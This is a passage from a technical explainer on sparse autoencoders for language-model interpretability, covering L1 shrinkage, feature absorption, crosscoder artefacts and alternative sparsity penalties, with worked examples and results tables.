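Shrinkage matters most when researchers put the reconstruction back into the language model. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that underestimated magnitudes can systematically distort the reconstructed activations and reduce loss recovered. Wright and Sharkey's results support this, since larger latents improved the model's predictions without any change in which latents were active.

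The penalty also affects experiments that change individual latents. In steering, researchers add a multiple of a latent's column to the model's activations to change its behaviour. If they choose the multiple from the latent's usual values, the intervention will be too weak. With λ = 1, a feature whose true strength is 1 appears as 0.5, so adding 0.5 times its column supplies only half the usual amount. Trying several strengths avoids this problem. Similarly, subtracting the latent's contribution to remove the feature removes only half of it.

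Comparisons between latents are also unreliable. Two perpendicular features with strengths of 2 and 1 give latents of 1.5 and 0.5, so the first appears three times as strong as the second instead of twice. Bal warns against using these magnitudes to rank features or set thresholds for detecting anomalies. The same threshold can correspond to different feature strengths in two SAEs trained with different values of λ.

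Shrinkage matters less for ranking inputs by how strongly they activate one latent, which researchers often do to work out what the latent represents, because subtracting the same amount from every active value leaves their order unchanged. However, Bal includes comparisons across inputs among the uses that shrinkage affects, and the formula for several latents shows how the order can change. Suppose λ = 1 and a feature occurs alone on one input with a strength of 1.2. Its latent is 0.7. On another input its strength is 1.5, but a second feature with a strength of 2 is also present, and the cosine similarity of their columns is −0.5. The first feature's latent is then 0.5, so the input with more of the feature ranks lower.

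If researchers only want to know whether a feature is present, the size of its latent does not matter as long as it stays above zero. Missing a feature is then a more serious error than shrinking its latent. A scaling factor can enlarge a latent of 0.5, but it leaves a latent of zero unchanged.

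## How does the penalty change which features are learned?

An SAE learns its dictionary as well as its latents, so training can also lower the L1 penalty by changing the dictionary's columns. This can happen even when the reconstruction is perfect, and the reconstruction error then doesn't reveal it. The best-known result is feature absorption, in which a latent for a general feature stays at zero on some inputs that contain the feature because a more specific latent reconstructs it instead.

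### A general and a specific feature

Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" as two perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1. The "short" feature never occurs without the "starts with S" feature. If each feature has its own column, the code for "short" is (1, 1) and the penalty is 2λ. If the second column is instead the sum of the two directions, divided by √2 to keep its length at 1, the code for "short" becomes (0, √2). The reconstruction is the same, but the penalty falls to √2·λ, about 1.41λ. Other words that start with S keep the code (1, 0). The loss is therefore lower, but the "starts with S" latent is now zero on "short".

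Shrinkage doesn't change this conclusion. At λ = 0.2, the lowest possible loss on "short" is 0.38 with separate columns and 0.27 with the merged column. A one-layer encoder can also produce the new codes, because if the general latent's encoder weights are the general direction minus the specific one, its pre-activation is 1 on other S-words and 0 on "short".

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that the penalty falls steadily as a dictionary moves from separate to merged columns. They add δ times the general direction to the specific column and raise δ from 0 to 1. Their proof lets this column grow longer, so full absorption halves the penalty on "short". With unit-length columns the saving is smaller, but the penalty still falls at every step:

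| δ | General latent | Specific latent | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

Gradient descent would therefore move away from the correct dictionary even if it started there.

By the triangle inequality, a sum of unit-length columns weighted by the latents can't be longer than the sum of the latents, so an exact reconstruction of x has a penalty of at least λ‖x‖. A single column that points along x reaches this minimum, so a large enough dictionary would have the lowest penalty if it had a separate column for every direction that occurs in the data.

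*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies the same loss with ideal codes instead of an encoder. An optimal dictionary never has a latent that is active only when another latent is active. This rules out separate latents for "starts with S" and "short", since "short" always starts with S. Sparse features that occur independently can keep their own latents. So an SAE breaking up a hierarchy is not evidence that the language model lacks one.

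The blog post *toy models of feature absorption in saes* describes SAEs with four latents, trained on four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, the merged latent had a value of 1.42 and the general latent was zero, almost exactly as calculated above.

Absorption can also occur when the specific feature sometimes appears without the general one, here 5% of the time. When both features were present, a weak penalty gave a general latent of 0.61 and a specific latent of 1.07, which fits a δ of about 0.39. A penalty four times as large gave 0 and 1.40. The merged column then reconstructed the specific feature badly when it appeared alone, producing half of the specific feature and an equal amount of the absent general feature.

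A merged column fixes the ratio between the two features, so it can't match a general feature whose strength varies. The general latent then makes up the difference. In one experiment, the general latent's activation was 0.20 when the general feature had a strength of 1, and zero when the strength was 0.75. The post calls this partial absorption.

Absorption requires the general latent's encoder weights to differ from its dictionary column. Forcing the two to be equal removed absorption in these toy models. However, SAEs with this constraint still appeared to show absorption on the language model Gemma 2 2B, according to the follow-up post *Broken Latents*.

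### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real SAEs using a feature whose presence they could check, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few worked examples and then prompted it to name the first letter of a new word. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the letter from the model's activations at that word. They compared the probe with latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, using the SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

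One SAE had a latent that was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for variants of "short" was active instead. The cosine similarity between the "short" latent's column and the probe's direction was 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But its activation was about five times as high, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than setting any other latent to zero. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent's column before setting the latent to zero.

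They counted such cases in four steps:

1. Find the main latents for each letter, adding another only if it raises the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03.
2. Select the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are zero.
3. For each word, estimate how much removing each active latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter relative to the other letters.
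4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe correctly assigns to the letter.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, although the rate varied widely between letters. They also found it in SAEs they had trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider SAEs had higher rates, presumably because they have room for more specific latents. Sparser SAEs also had higher rates, and their first-letter latents had high precision but missed many words. The latents of less sparse SAEs caught more words but gave more false alarms, and no SAE's latents matched the probe.

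Making the SAE narrower does not solve the problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features into one latent, because this lowers reconstruction error.

The absorption rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out words on which the main latent is weakly active and words where several latents share the absorbed feature. It also can't detect absorption after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another position. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead measures how much of the probe's direction each latent supplies, so it doesn't need to remove latents. But first letters are an extreme case, since a given word always starts with the same letter. Features that overlap less regularly may be absorbed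 less.

### Which part of the effect belongs to L1?

Any objective that rewards having fewer active latents can favour absorption. In the worked example, merging reduces the number of active latents on "short" from two to one. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *C²R* that L1 and TopK each favour absorption. For L1, the merged latent's activation is smaller than the sum of the two activations it replaces. For TopK, merging frees one of the k places for another feature, which improves the reconstruction.

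Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK SAEs on Llama 3.2 1B and in a toy BatchTopK SAE with no L1 penalty. Most of their evidence came from the Gemma Scope SAEs, which use JumpReLU instead of an L1 penalty. The first-letter experiments are therefore good evidence that sparse training causes absorption, but they don't show that L1 is worse than the alternatives.

As the table above shows, L1 falls gradually as the columns merge, while L0 falls only when the general latent reaches zero. The reduction in L1 also depends on the angle between the features. If their cosine similarity is c, merging reduces the penalty on an input with both features from 2λ to √(2 + 2c)·λ. The penalty falls by 0.27λ for c = 0.5 and by λ for c = −0.5, whereas L0 falls by one in both cases.

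A penalty on L0 can also cause a different kind of merging. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family of related features, such as types of fruit, that share one direction of length 1. Each also has its own perpendicular part of length α. If k of them are present, separate latents reconstruct the input exactly at a penalty of kλ. A single latent for the shared direction has a penalty of λ but leaves a squared error of α²k, so its loss is lower when

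λ > α²k/(k − 1)

For k = 3 and α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.375. Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, but here the specific features disappear, whereas in the first-letter experiments the general latent fails to activate on some inputs where it should.

### Features that only seem new

L1 causes a problem when researchers compare a base language model with its chat version using a crosscoder, an SAE that reconstructs the activations of both models with the same latents. Each latent has one decoder column for each model. If a latent's column for the base model is close to zero in length, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model, so researchers took such "chat-only" latents as a sign of what chat training had added.

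*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that many of these latents represent features that both models have. A crosscoder doesn't fix the length of its columns, and its L1 penalty multiplies each latent by the sum of the lengths of its two columns. This leads to two artefacts.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes the base model's column for a feature which that model represents only weakly. Suppose the feature has a strength of 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and λ = 1. With a squared-error loss, soft thresholding applies to each model separately, so the contributions become 1.5 and 0. An ordinary SAE trained on the two activation vectors joined together would shrink both contributions by the same proportion, to about 1.51 and 0.30.

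In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared feature with two latents, one for each model. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 in both models. A single shared latent has a penalty of λ(1 + 1). A chat-only latent and a base-only latent have penalties of λ each, so the total is the same and L1 does not favour the shared latent. If the models also use the feature on partly different inputs, describing it fully with a shared latent takes three latents (one shared, one chat-only and one base-only). Two separate latents describe it equally well and leave one latent free for another feature. BatchTopK favours the shared latent because it counts as one active latent instead of two.

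To test whether a chat-only latent is genuine, Minder and colleagues find the single factor that scales its contribution to best fit the base model's activations. They do the same for the chat model and divide the first factor by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. To find the cause of a high ratio, they repeat the test separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activations and on the reconstruction error. If the feature is in the error, the cause is complete shrinkage. If other latents have already reconstructed it, the cause is decoupling.

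The table compares L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders trained with similar L0 on several pairs of models. It shows how many latents appeared unique to the fine-tuned model, and how many of those were false positives, meaning that their ratio was above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: apparently unique | L1: false | BatchTopK: apparently unique | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
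| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

Of the 3,176 latents that looked most specific to the chat model in each Gemma chat crosscoder, 301 had ratios below 0.2 with BatchTopK, compared with 13 with L1, so BatchTopK did not simply find fewer features. However, BatchTopK is biased towards shared latents. It selects one that improves both reconstructions by 0.6 over a chat-only latent that improves one reconstruction by 1.0, so it may miss some features that really are new.

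Minder and colleagues also added groups of these latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. With BatchTopK, the half of the latents that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first nine tokens of a response, and the other half closed 6%. With L1, the half that looked most chat-specific did no better than the other. When all latents were included, both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap. The L1 crosscoder therefore captured the difference between the models about as well, but the lengths of its columns were a misleading guide to which latents held that difference. These experiments covered only the middle layers of fairly small models.

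### Can a merged latent be a legitimate description?

If the word is "short", adding that it starts with S is redundant, so absorption can be seen as efficient coding. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes comparing SAEs by the length of the message needed to communicate their latents, and treats feature splitting as undesirable only in some cases.

In the toy model, the general feature occurs alone on 20% of inputs and together with the specific one on 5%. If we encode each latent separately, stating which of the two are active takes an average of 1.10 bits per input with separate columns and 1.01 bits with a merged one. If we instead use the fact that the specific feature never occurs without the general one, we need only 0.99 bits with either dictionary. The merged latent therefore gives a shorter description only if we ignore how the latents are related.

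A sparser description isn't always more informative. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every input perfectly with one active latent and still reveal no structure.

The better test is to change only the "starts with S" part of the activations on "short". If the language model uses the merged feature as a unit, this should have no separate effect on spelling. In Chanin and colleagues' example, the latent affected spelling only through that part, which suggests that the model still uses the general feature on "short". But they describe this test for only one word. Stronger evidence would come from replacing the S direction with that of another letter on many absorbed words, and checking that the model spells each word differently but still uses it with the same meaning.

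Adding a direction and observing its effect is not enough. When Zhang and colleagues did this in Pythia-160M, the direction for a general category raised the model's score for that category by the same median amount as the directions for its members did.

New data can help tell the two interpretations apart when two features usually, but not always, occur together. A merged latent reconstructs them in a fixed ratio, so it should reconstruct text with a different ratio badly. Dorrell found that real SAEs satisfy his conditions for an optimal dictionary on their training data but increasingly violate them as the data becomes less similar. This suggests that some of the co-occurrence patterns that shape a dictionary are specific to its training data. New data can't help with "short", because the word always starts with S, so only interventions on the model can distinguish the interpretations.

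## What can replace the plain L1 penalty, and does it do better?

A plain L1 penalty has the same slope λ for every latent, whether weakly or strongly active, and it affects both which latents are active and how large their activations are. Alternatives change the shape of the penalty, give each latent its own weight, separate the choice of active latents from the estimate of their size, or control the number of active latents directly. Several of these alternatives reconstruct activations more accurately than L1 at the same L0. The evidence that their latents are easier to interpret is much weaker, and most of the alternatives are harder to train.

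### Penalties that flatten for large values

Suppose the dictionary has a single column, the input's projection onto it is z, and the penalty is λp(f) instead of λf. Setting the slope of the loss to zero shows that an active latent satisfies

f = z − (λ/2)p′(f)

where p′ is the slope of p. Shrinkage therefore depends on how steep the penalty is at the latent's own value. L1 has p′ = 1 everywhere, so every active latent loses λ/2. A penalty that is steep near zero and flat further out can remove weak latents and leave strong ones almost unchanged. The table shows the best latent for λ = 1.

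| Penalty | Slope p′(f) | z = 0.8 | z = 2 | z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1: f | 1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Square root: √f | 1/(2√f) | 0 | 1.81 | 4.89 |
| Logarithm: ln(1 + f) | 1/(1 + f) | 0.46 | 1.82 | 4.92 |
| Hyperbolic tangent: tanh f | 1 − tanh² f | 0.36 | 1.96 | 5.00 |
| SCAD | 1 up to f = 1, then falls linearly to 0 at f = 3 | 0.3 | 1.67 | 5 |
| MCP | falls linearly from 1 at f = 0 to 0 at f = 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 5 |

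SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation) and MCP (minimax concave penalty) are penalties from statistics. The user chooses where their slope reaches zero, and latents beyond that point do not shrink. SCAD, MCP and tanh level off, so every strong latent adds about the same amount to the loss, as it would under an L0 penalty. The square-root penalty is infinitely steep at zero. With λ = 1, the latent stays at 0 until the projection reaches 0.94, then jumps to 0.63.

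A penalty on individual latents must be non-convex to have the same threshold as L1 but shrink active latents less. The slope of a convex penalty never falls as the latent grows, so if the penalty sets every projection up to t to zero, its slope is large enough to shrink every active latent by at least t. L1 shrinks them by exactly t.

With one column, the squared error can curve upwards enough to keep the whole loss convex, and it does for every penalty in the table except the square root. This fails when there are more latents than dimensions, because some changes to the code then affect only the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Take two identical columns whose latents must add up to 1. The logarithmic penalty is 0.69λ for (1, 0) and (0, 1) but 0.81λ for (½, ½), so (1, 0) and (0, 1) are separate minima. L1 gives all three codes the same penalty, whereas the logarithm favours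 a code with one active latent. The starting point determines which of the two minima an algorithm finds.

SAE training is non-convex anyway, so this may matter less than it does in regression. Karvonen and colleagues reduce the risk by starting with L1 and gradually lowering p in the penalty Σ f^p, a method they call p-annealing. It improved their SAEs on standard metrics and on tests based on known properties of board games. A better score may not mean better latents, though. Rajamanoharan and colleagues cite Anthropic's experiments with a tanh penalty as an example of how L0 and loss recovered can give an incomplete picture of an SAE's quality.

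Flattening the penalty doesn't remove the incentive for feature absorption either. In the earlier example of "starts with S" and "short", merging the two lowers an L1 penalty by 29%, a square-root penalty by 41% and a tanh penalty by 42%.

### Adaptive weights

The adaptive Lasso, which Hui Zou proposed in 2006, reduces shrinkage by solving two convex problems. It first estimates the coefficients, then fits them again with the penalty

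λ Σ w_j|f_j|, where w_j = 1/|f̂_j|^γ

and f̂_j is the first estimate. Strong coefficients get small weights and therefore shrink less. With a single column, γ = 1, λ = 1 and the projection as the first estimate, projections of 0.8, 2 and 5 give latents of 0.18, 1.75 and 4.9. For γ = 1, the second fit amounts to replacing a logarithmic penalty with its tangent at the first estimate.

An SAE computes each code in one pass, so it has no first estimate for the input. Chaudhry and colleagues instead calculate one weight per latent from its past activations:

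1. After each batch, update a running average ā_j of each latent's activation, including the inputs on which it is zero.
2. Take the 5% of latents with the highest averages and compute their mean, ā_ref.
3. Set w_j = (ā_ref/(ā_j + 10⁻⁵))^γ, with γ = 0.5, and limit the result to between 0.01 and 10.

All weights stay at 1 early in training, because a latent that starts badly would otherwise get the maximum penalty and might never recover.

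Unlike the adaptive Lasso, this rule uses an average, ā_j, that depends on how often a latent is active as well as how strong it is. A latent with a strength of 5 on 0.1% of inputs has an average of 0.005, and one with a strength of 1 on 10% of inputs has an average of 0.1. The stronger but rarer latent gets a weight about 4.5 times as large. At least 95% of latents have averages no higher than ā_ref, so their weights are at least about 1. For the same λ, most latents therefore shrink at least as much as under plain L1.

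Chaudhry and colleagues also add a squared L2 penalty, which makes the method an adaptive elastic net. In the convention used here, the loss is

‖x − Df‖² + λ Σ w_j f_j + κ‖f‖²

The extra term is meant to make the best code easier for a one-layer encoder to learn. Chaudhry and colleagues blame dead latents on abrupt changes in the best code. The encoder would need very large weights to follow these changes, and gradient descent tends not to reach them, so training pushes the pre-activations of the affected latents below zero instead. Chaudhry and colleagues prove that with the squared penalty and fixed weights, the best code changes by at most 1/(2√κ) times the change in the input.

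In the Llama experiments κ was 0.0002, so the bound is a factor of about 35. The earlier example, with two columns at a cosine similarity of 0.99, had a factor of only about nine without any squared penalty, so the bound is too loose to rule out that kind of instability. The squared penalty may help more when many overlapping columns are active together. If two columns are identical, it also favours splitting the activation equally between them, which doubles the number of active latents.

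A second theorem shows that, under idealised assumptions, the method identifies the latents that are active on at least some inputs and removes L1 shrinkage. It does not show that the method identifies which latents should be active on a particular input. In the limit that the theorem describes, the L1 penalty on all the identified latents disappears and only the requirement f ≥ 0 can still produce zeros, so the theorem does not guarantee sparse codes.

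The table compares the adaptive elastic net with TopK, which keeps the k largest latents. The synthetic data came from 1,024 columns in 256 dimensions, with typical cosine similarities of about 0.9.

| Data | Target L0 | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, adaptive | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 47.0% | 50.7% |
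| Synthetic | 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 54.7% | 66.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 50.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 65.6% | 46.9% |

On the synthetic data, the adaptive design was better on both measures. On the language models, it usually had fewer dead latents but always explained less variance, and much less on Llama. The comparison of dead latents is biased towards the adaptive design, because Chaudhry and colleagues trained TopK without the auxiliary loss that researchers normally use to revive dead latents. They did not test whether people could interpret the latents.

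Both the adaptive weights and the squared penalty seem necessary. Adaptive weights alone often led to codes with almost no active latents, and the squared penalty alone gave an L0 above 200 on Pythia-70M. The reason the combination works is unclear. Chaudhry and colleagues say latents are used more evenly because frequently active ones are penalised more heavily, but their formula penalises those latents more lightly.

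### Separating selection from magnitude

An encoder has to determine which latents are active and how strong they are. Only the selection needs a sparsity penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore compute the two separately in their Gated SAEs. For each latent, with encoder weights w, the encoder computes

g = w · (x − b) + c

m = e^r · w · (x − b) + c′

The latent is ReLU(m) if g is positive and zero otherwise. The gate g and the magnitude m use the same direction w, but the magnitude has its own learned scale e^r and bias c′.

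The gate is either open or closed, so small changes to it have no effect on the reconstruction and give no gradient. Training gets around this with a loss of three terms:

‖x − Df‖² + λ‖ReLU(g)‖₁ + ‖x − D*ReLU(g)‖²

Here x is again the input minus b, and D* is a copy of the dictionary that the third term cannot change. The L1 penalty alone would close every gate. The third term counteracts it by requiring the positive gate values to reconstruct the input as well.

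The sum of the last two terms is the ordinary L1 loss for a fixed dictionary. With a single column, the gate therefore learns soft thresholding and opens when z is above λ/2, while the magnitude can equal z. With λ = 1, projections of 0.3, 0.8 and 2.0 give latents of 0, 0.8 and 2.0. This removes the shrinkage, but a feature weaker than λ/2 is still set to zero.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested Gated SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Gated SAEs had a better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered than the L1 baseline at every site tested, even though the baseline had 50% more latents to equalise training compute. At many sites, they needed only half as many active latents for the same loss recovered. Their reconstructions also had almost no overall bias in length. Part of the advantage may come from weakly active latents in the baseline, which raise its L0 without contributing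 much. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that removing these after training could close some of the gap with little effort.

"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" tested how much of the gain came from correcting magnitudes by freezing a trained L1 SAE's encoder and decoder directions and learning only a new scale and shift for each latent's magnitude. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated SAE, so most of the improvement came from better directions. Letting the third loss term change the dictionary also made Gated SAEs worse, which fits the idea that L1 harms the dictionary as well as the latents.

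Human raters labelled 342 latents as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which design each came from. On a scale from 0 to 2, Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. Gated latents therefore seem at least comparable in interpretability, but halving L0 did not make them clearly easier to understand.

### Penalising or fixing the count

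With its shared encoder weights, a Gated SAE computes the same function as a JumpReLU encoder, which outputs z if z is above a threshold θ and zero otherwise. In the notation above, θ = c′ − e^r c. JumpReLU SAEs drop the L1 penalty and learn the threshold by minimising

‖x − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₀

This is the fixed cost per active latent from the earlier comparison of penalties, so for one column the best threshold is √λ.

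The gradient is again the difficulty, because raising θ slightly has no effect unless an input's pre-activation lies right at the threshold. Training therefore computes gradients as if the jump were a narrow ramp, so that inputs near the threshold can change θ. The width of this ramp, called the bandwidth, is another setting to choose. If it is too narrow, the gradient is noisy because few inputs contribute, and if it is too wide, the gradient is less accurate.

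TopK and BatchTopK train on reconstruction error alone, with no sparsity penalty. TopK gives every input k active latents, while BatchTopK lets the number vary between inputs as long as it averages k across the batch. Suppose k = 2 and a batch has two inputs, with pre-activations of (5, 1, 0.5) and (4, 3, 2). TopK keeps 5 and 1 for the first input, and 4 and 3 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values in the batch (5, 4, 3 and 2), so the first input has one active latent and the second has three.

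Neither method penalises the size of a latent, so neither creates pressure to shrink it. But a latent that isn't selected gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, even if its pre-activation is positive. Researchers usually add an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active latents miss.

### Comparing the designs on known features

A comparison is only fair if the designs have similar L0, and on a language model nobody knows the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso address both problems in SynthSAEBench. They generate activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions and include several complications that real features probably have:

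- Feature frequencies follow a power law, so a few features are common and most are rare.
- 10,880 features belong to 128 hierarchies, in which a feature can occur only if its parent does.
- Features with the same parent never occur together, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.
- Weak random correlations link features across the whole set.

Each SAE has 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because this is probably also true of SAEs trained on real language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained every design at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each, and adjusted λ automatically to reach the target L0. They measured the variance explained, how closely the dictionary columns matched the true directions, and how well each latent detected its best-matching feature.

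The L1 SAE trailed most clearly with deeper hierarchies. At an L0 of 25, it performed poorly on every measure, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU were in the middle. This fits the earlier finding that sparsity penalties favour absorption in hierarchies, although BatchTopK and JumpReLU create a similar incentive.

The exception was that L1 learned the best dictionary when the strength of each feature varied widely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave all features the same standard deviation and raised it from 0.5 to 10, with average strengths of about 4 to 5. Every design became worse at reconstruction and detection, because weak occurrences are hard to distinguish from interference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why the L1 dictionary held up best. The result applies only to the dictionary, so it doesn't mean that L1 latents were better detectors.

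In the main comparison, Matryoshka SAEs produced the best dictionary and the best detectors. They use BatchTopK but also require the first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents to reconstruct the input on their own, which encourages the early latents to represent general features. Their best average F1 score was about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for simple supervised classifiers, and they reconstructed the activations relatively poorly. Matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time, gave the most accurate reconstructions, but its latents matched the true features poorly. A lower reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a replacement for L1 has learned better features.

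### Can an L1 SAE catch up?

In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin and Yu (2026) replaced the activation function of released SAEs with a trainable one. It is a ratio of two polynomials that all latents share, and it adds only 20 parameters. They then trained the whole SAE further on about 20 million tokens, penalising the squared relative difference between a smoothed count of active latents and a target L0.

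The table shows their results for SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160m. The "rational" SAEs started from the L1 SAEs directly above them in the table. A latent counts as live if it was active at least once across about 4 million tokens.

| Design | L0 | Squared error × 100 | Live latents | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 79 | 3.04 | 75.9% | 92.9% |
| Rational, from L1 | 79 | 2.12 | 98.7% | 96.3% |
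| JumpReLU | 75 | 1.98 | 87.9% | 97.0% |
| TopK | 80 | 1.91 | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| L1 | 336 | 1.55 | 76.4% | 97.6% |
| Rational, from L1 | 336 | 0.58 | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| JumpReLU | 326 | 0.56 | 63.7% | 99.5% |
| TopK | 320 | 0.54 | 66.3% | 99.5% |

At an L0 of about 80, the L1 SAE's error was 59% higher than TopK's, and at about 330 it was almost three times as high. The rational SAEs closed most of this gap after a little extra training. When Yin and Yu started from a TopK SAE instead, the error at an L0 of about 80 fell only from 1.91 to 1.88.

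With an L1 penalty in place of the target count, the rational SAE stayed on the original trade-off curve between sparsity and accuracy, whatever the penalty weight λ. This is plausible because, for a given dictionary, the best code under an L1 penalty doesn't depend on the encoder's activation function. A more flexible encoder can get closer to that code, but the code itself is still shrunken. Retraining an ordinary ReLU SAE with the target count barely helped either, so the gain seems to need both the rational activation and the target count.

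However, an earlier version of the paper reported improvements from training with an L1 penalty, so the negative result may depend on the training setup. Yin and Yu also used an auxiliary loss for dead latents, which probably explains part of the rise in live latents. When they trained classifiers on the latents for eight tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news article, the lower error had little effect on accuracy. For an L1 SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 160, average accuracy was 93.69% before the change and 93.71% after it.

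### What the replacements cost

A gated SAE takes about 50% more compute per training step than an L1 SAE of the same width, because the decoder has to run twice. Total training time usually increases by less, since much of it goes into producing or loading the language model's activations.

Auxiliary losses add further settings and do not always prevent dead latents. In SynthSAEBench, BatchTopK still had some dead latents at an L0 of 15, although most of these fired very rarely rather than never. The L1 SAEs did not have this problem, even without an auxiliary loss, as long as λ rose gradually at the start of training. Among the released SAEs for Pythia-160m with 65,536 latents and an L0 between 125 and 192, about 69% of latents were live with L1, 66% with TopK and only 18% with JumpReLU. The newer designs can therefore be more accurate while using less of their dictionary.

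Jumps also make some later analyses harder. Near its threshold, a JumpReLU or Gated latent can go from zero to a substantial value when the input changes slightly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that this causes problems for integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each latent contributes to the model's output by adding up gradients along a path between two inputs. If a latent jumps between two points on the path, the gradients at those points miss the change.

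## How is the penalty weight set in practice?

Researchers usually train several SAEs with different values of λ and compare their sparsity and accuracy, or let a program adjust λ during training until L0 reaches a target. A value from another project is at best a starting point, because its effect depends on the size of the activations and how the code computes the loss.

### Why a value of λ does not carry over

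Suppose we double every input x and every latent in its code f. The squared error becomes four times as large, but the L1 norm only doubles:

‖2x − D(2f)‖² + λ‖2f‖₁ = 4(‖x − Df‖² + (λ/2)‖f‖₁)

With doubled inputs, λ therefore has the effect λ/2 had before, so we must double λ to keep the same support. For example, with λ = 1 and a single column, a projection of 0.4 gives a latent of zero. Doubling the input raises the projection to 0.8 and the latent to 0.3. If λ is also doubled to 2, the latent stays at zero.

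How the code adds up the loss matters just as much. Many programs average the squared error over the n dimensions of the input instead of summing it, which makes the same λ n times as strong. The table converts another project's penalty weight a into the convention used here. If several rows apply, we multiply their factors.

| Difference from the convention used here | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|
| ½ before the squared error | 2a |
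| Squared error averaged over n dimensions | na |
| L1 penalty averaged over m latents | a/m |
| Inputs divided by s before training | sa |

As explained earlier, λ controls sparsity only if training can't avoid the penalty by shrinking latents and lengthening their columns. One remedy is to reset every column to length 1 after each training step. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) instead lets the columns have any length and multiplies each latent by the length of its column in the penalty:

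λ Σ f_j‖d_j‖

Halving f_j and doubling d_j leaves this product unchanged. After training, the researchers divide each column by its length and multiply the latent's encoder weights and bias by that length. This gives an SAE with unit-length columns and the same reconstructions, so its λ needs no conversion. They believe this was their most important change since *Towards Monosemanticity*, although they did not test every change separately.

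To make λ more comparable between models, Anthropic also multiplies all inputs by one constant so that their average length is √n. One argument for √n is that an input of that length has a projection of typical size 1 onto a random direction, whatever n is. With the recommended default of λ = 5, the threshold of λ/2 is then 2.5 times that typical size.

Chaudhry and colleagues scale each input separately to length 1. This prevents short inputs from getting an all-zero code just because they are shorter than λ/2, but it discards any information in their length. Even with this scaling, they had to retune λ when moving from Pythia-70M to Llama 3.1 8B, although they could keep their other regularisation settings.

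### An example from fine-tuning

Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, trained SAEs on the changes that LoRA fine-tuning made to the activations of Gemma-2-9B. LoRA fine-tunes a language model by training a small set of additional weights. The changes were about 18 times as long in layer 38 as in layer 5. If they were otherwise alike, layer 38 would need a λ about 18 times as large to give the same supports.

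The table shows the search for a suitable λ in layer 5, where the inputs had an average length of 18.1. In some runs, Prasanth K first divided the inputs by this average. The third column converts the λ values from those runs back to the original scale.

| Inputs | λ | λ on the original scale | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 7,941 |
| Original | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2,957 |
| Normalised | 0.08 | 1.5 | 42.9 |
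| Normalised | 0.12 | 2.2 | 53.2 |
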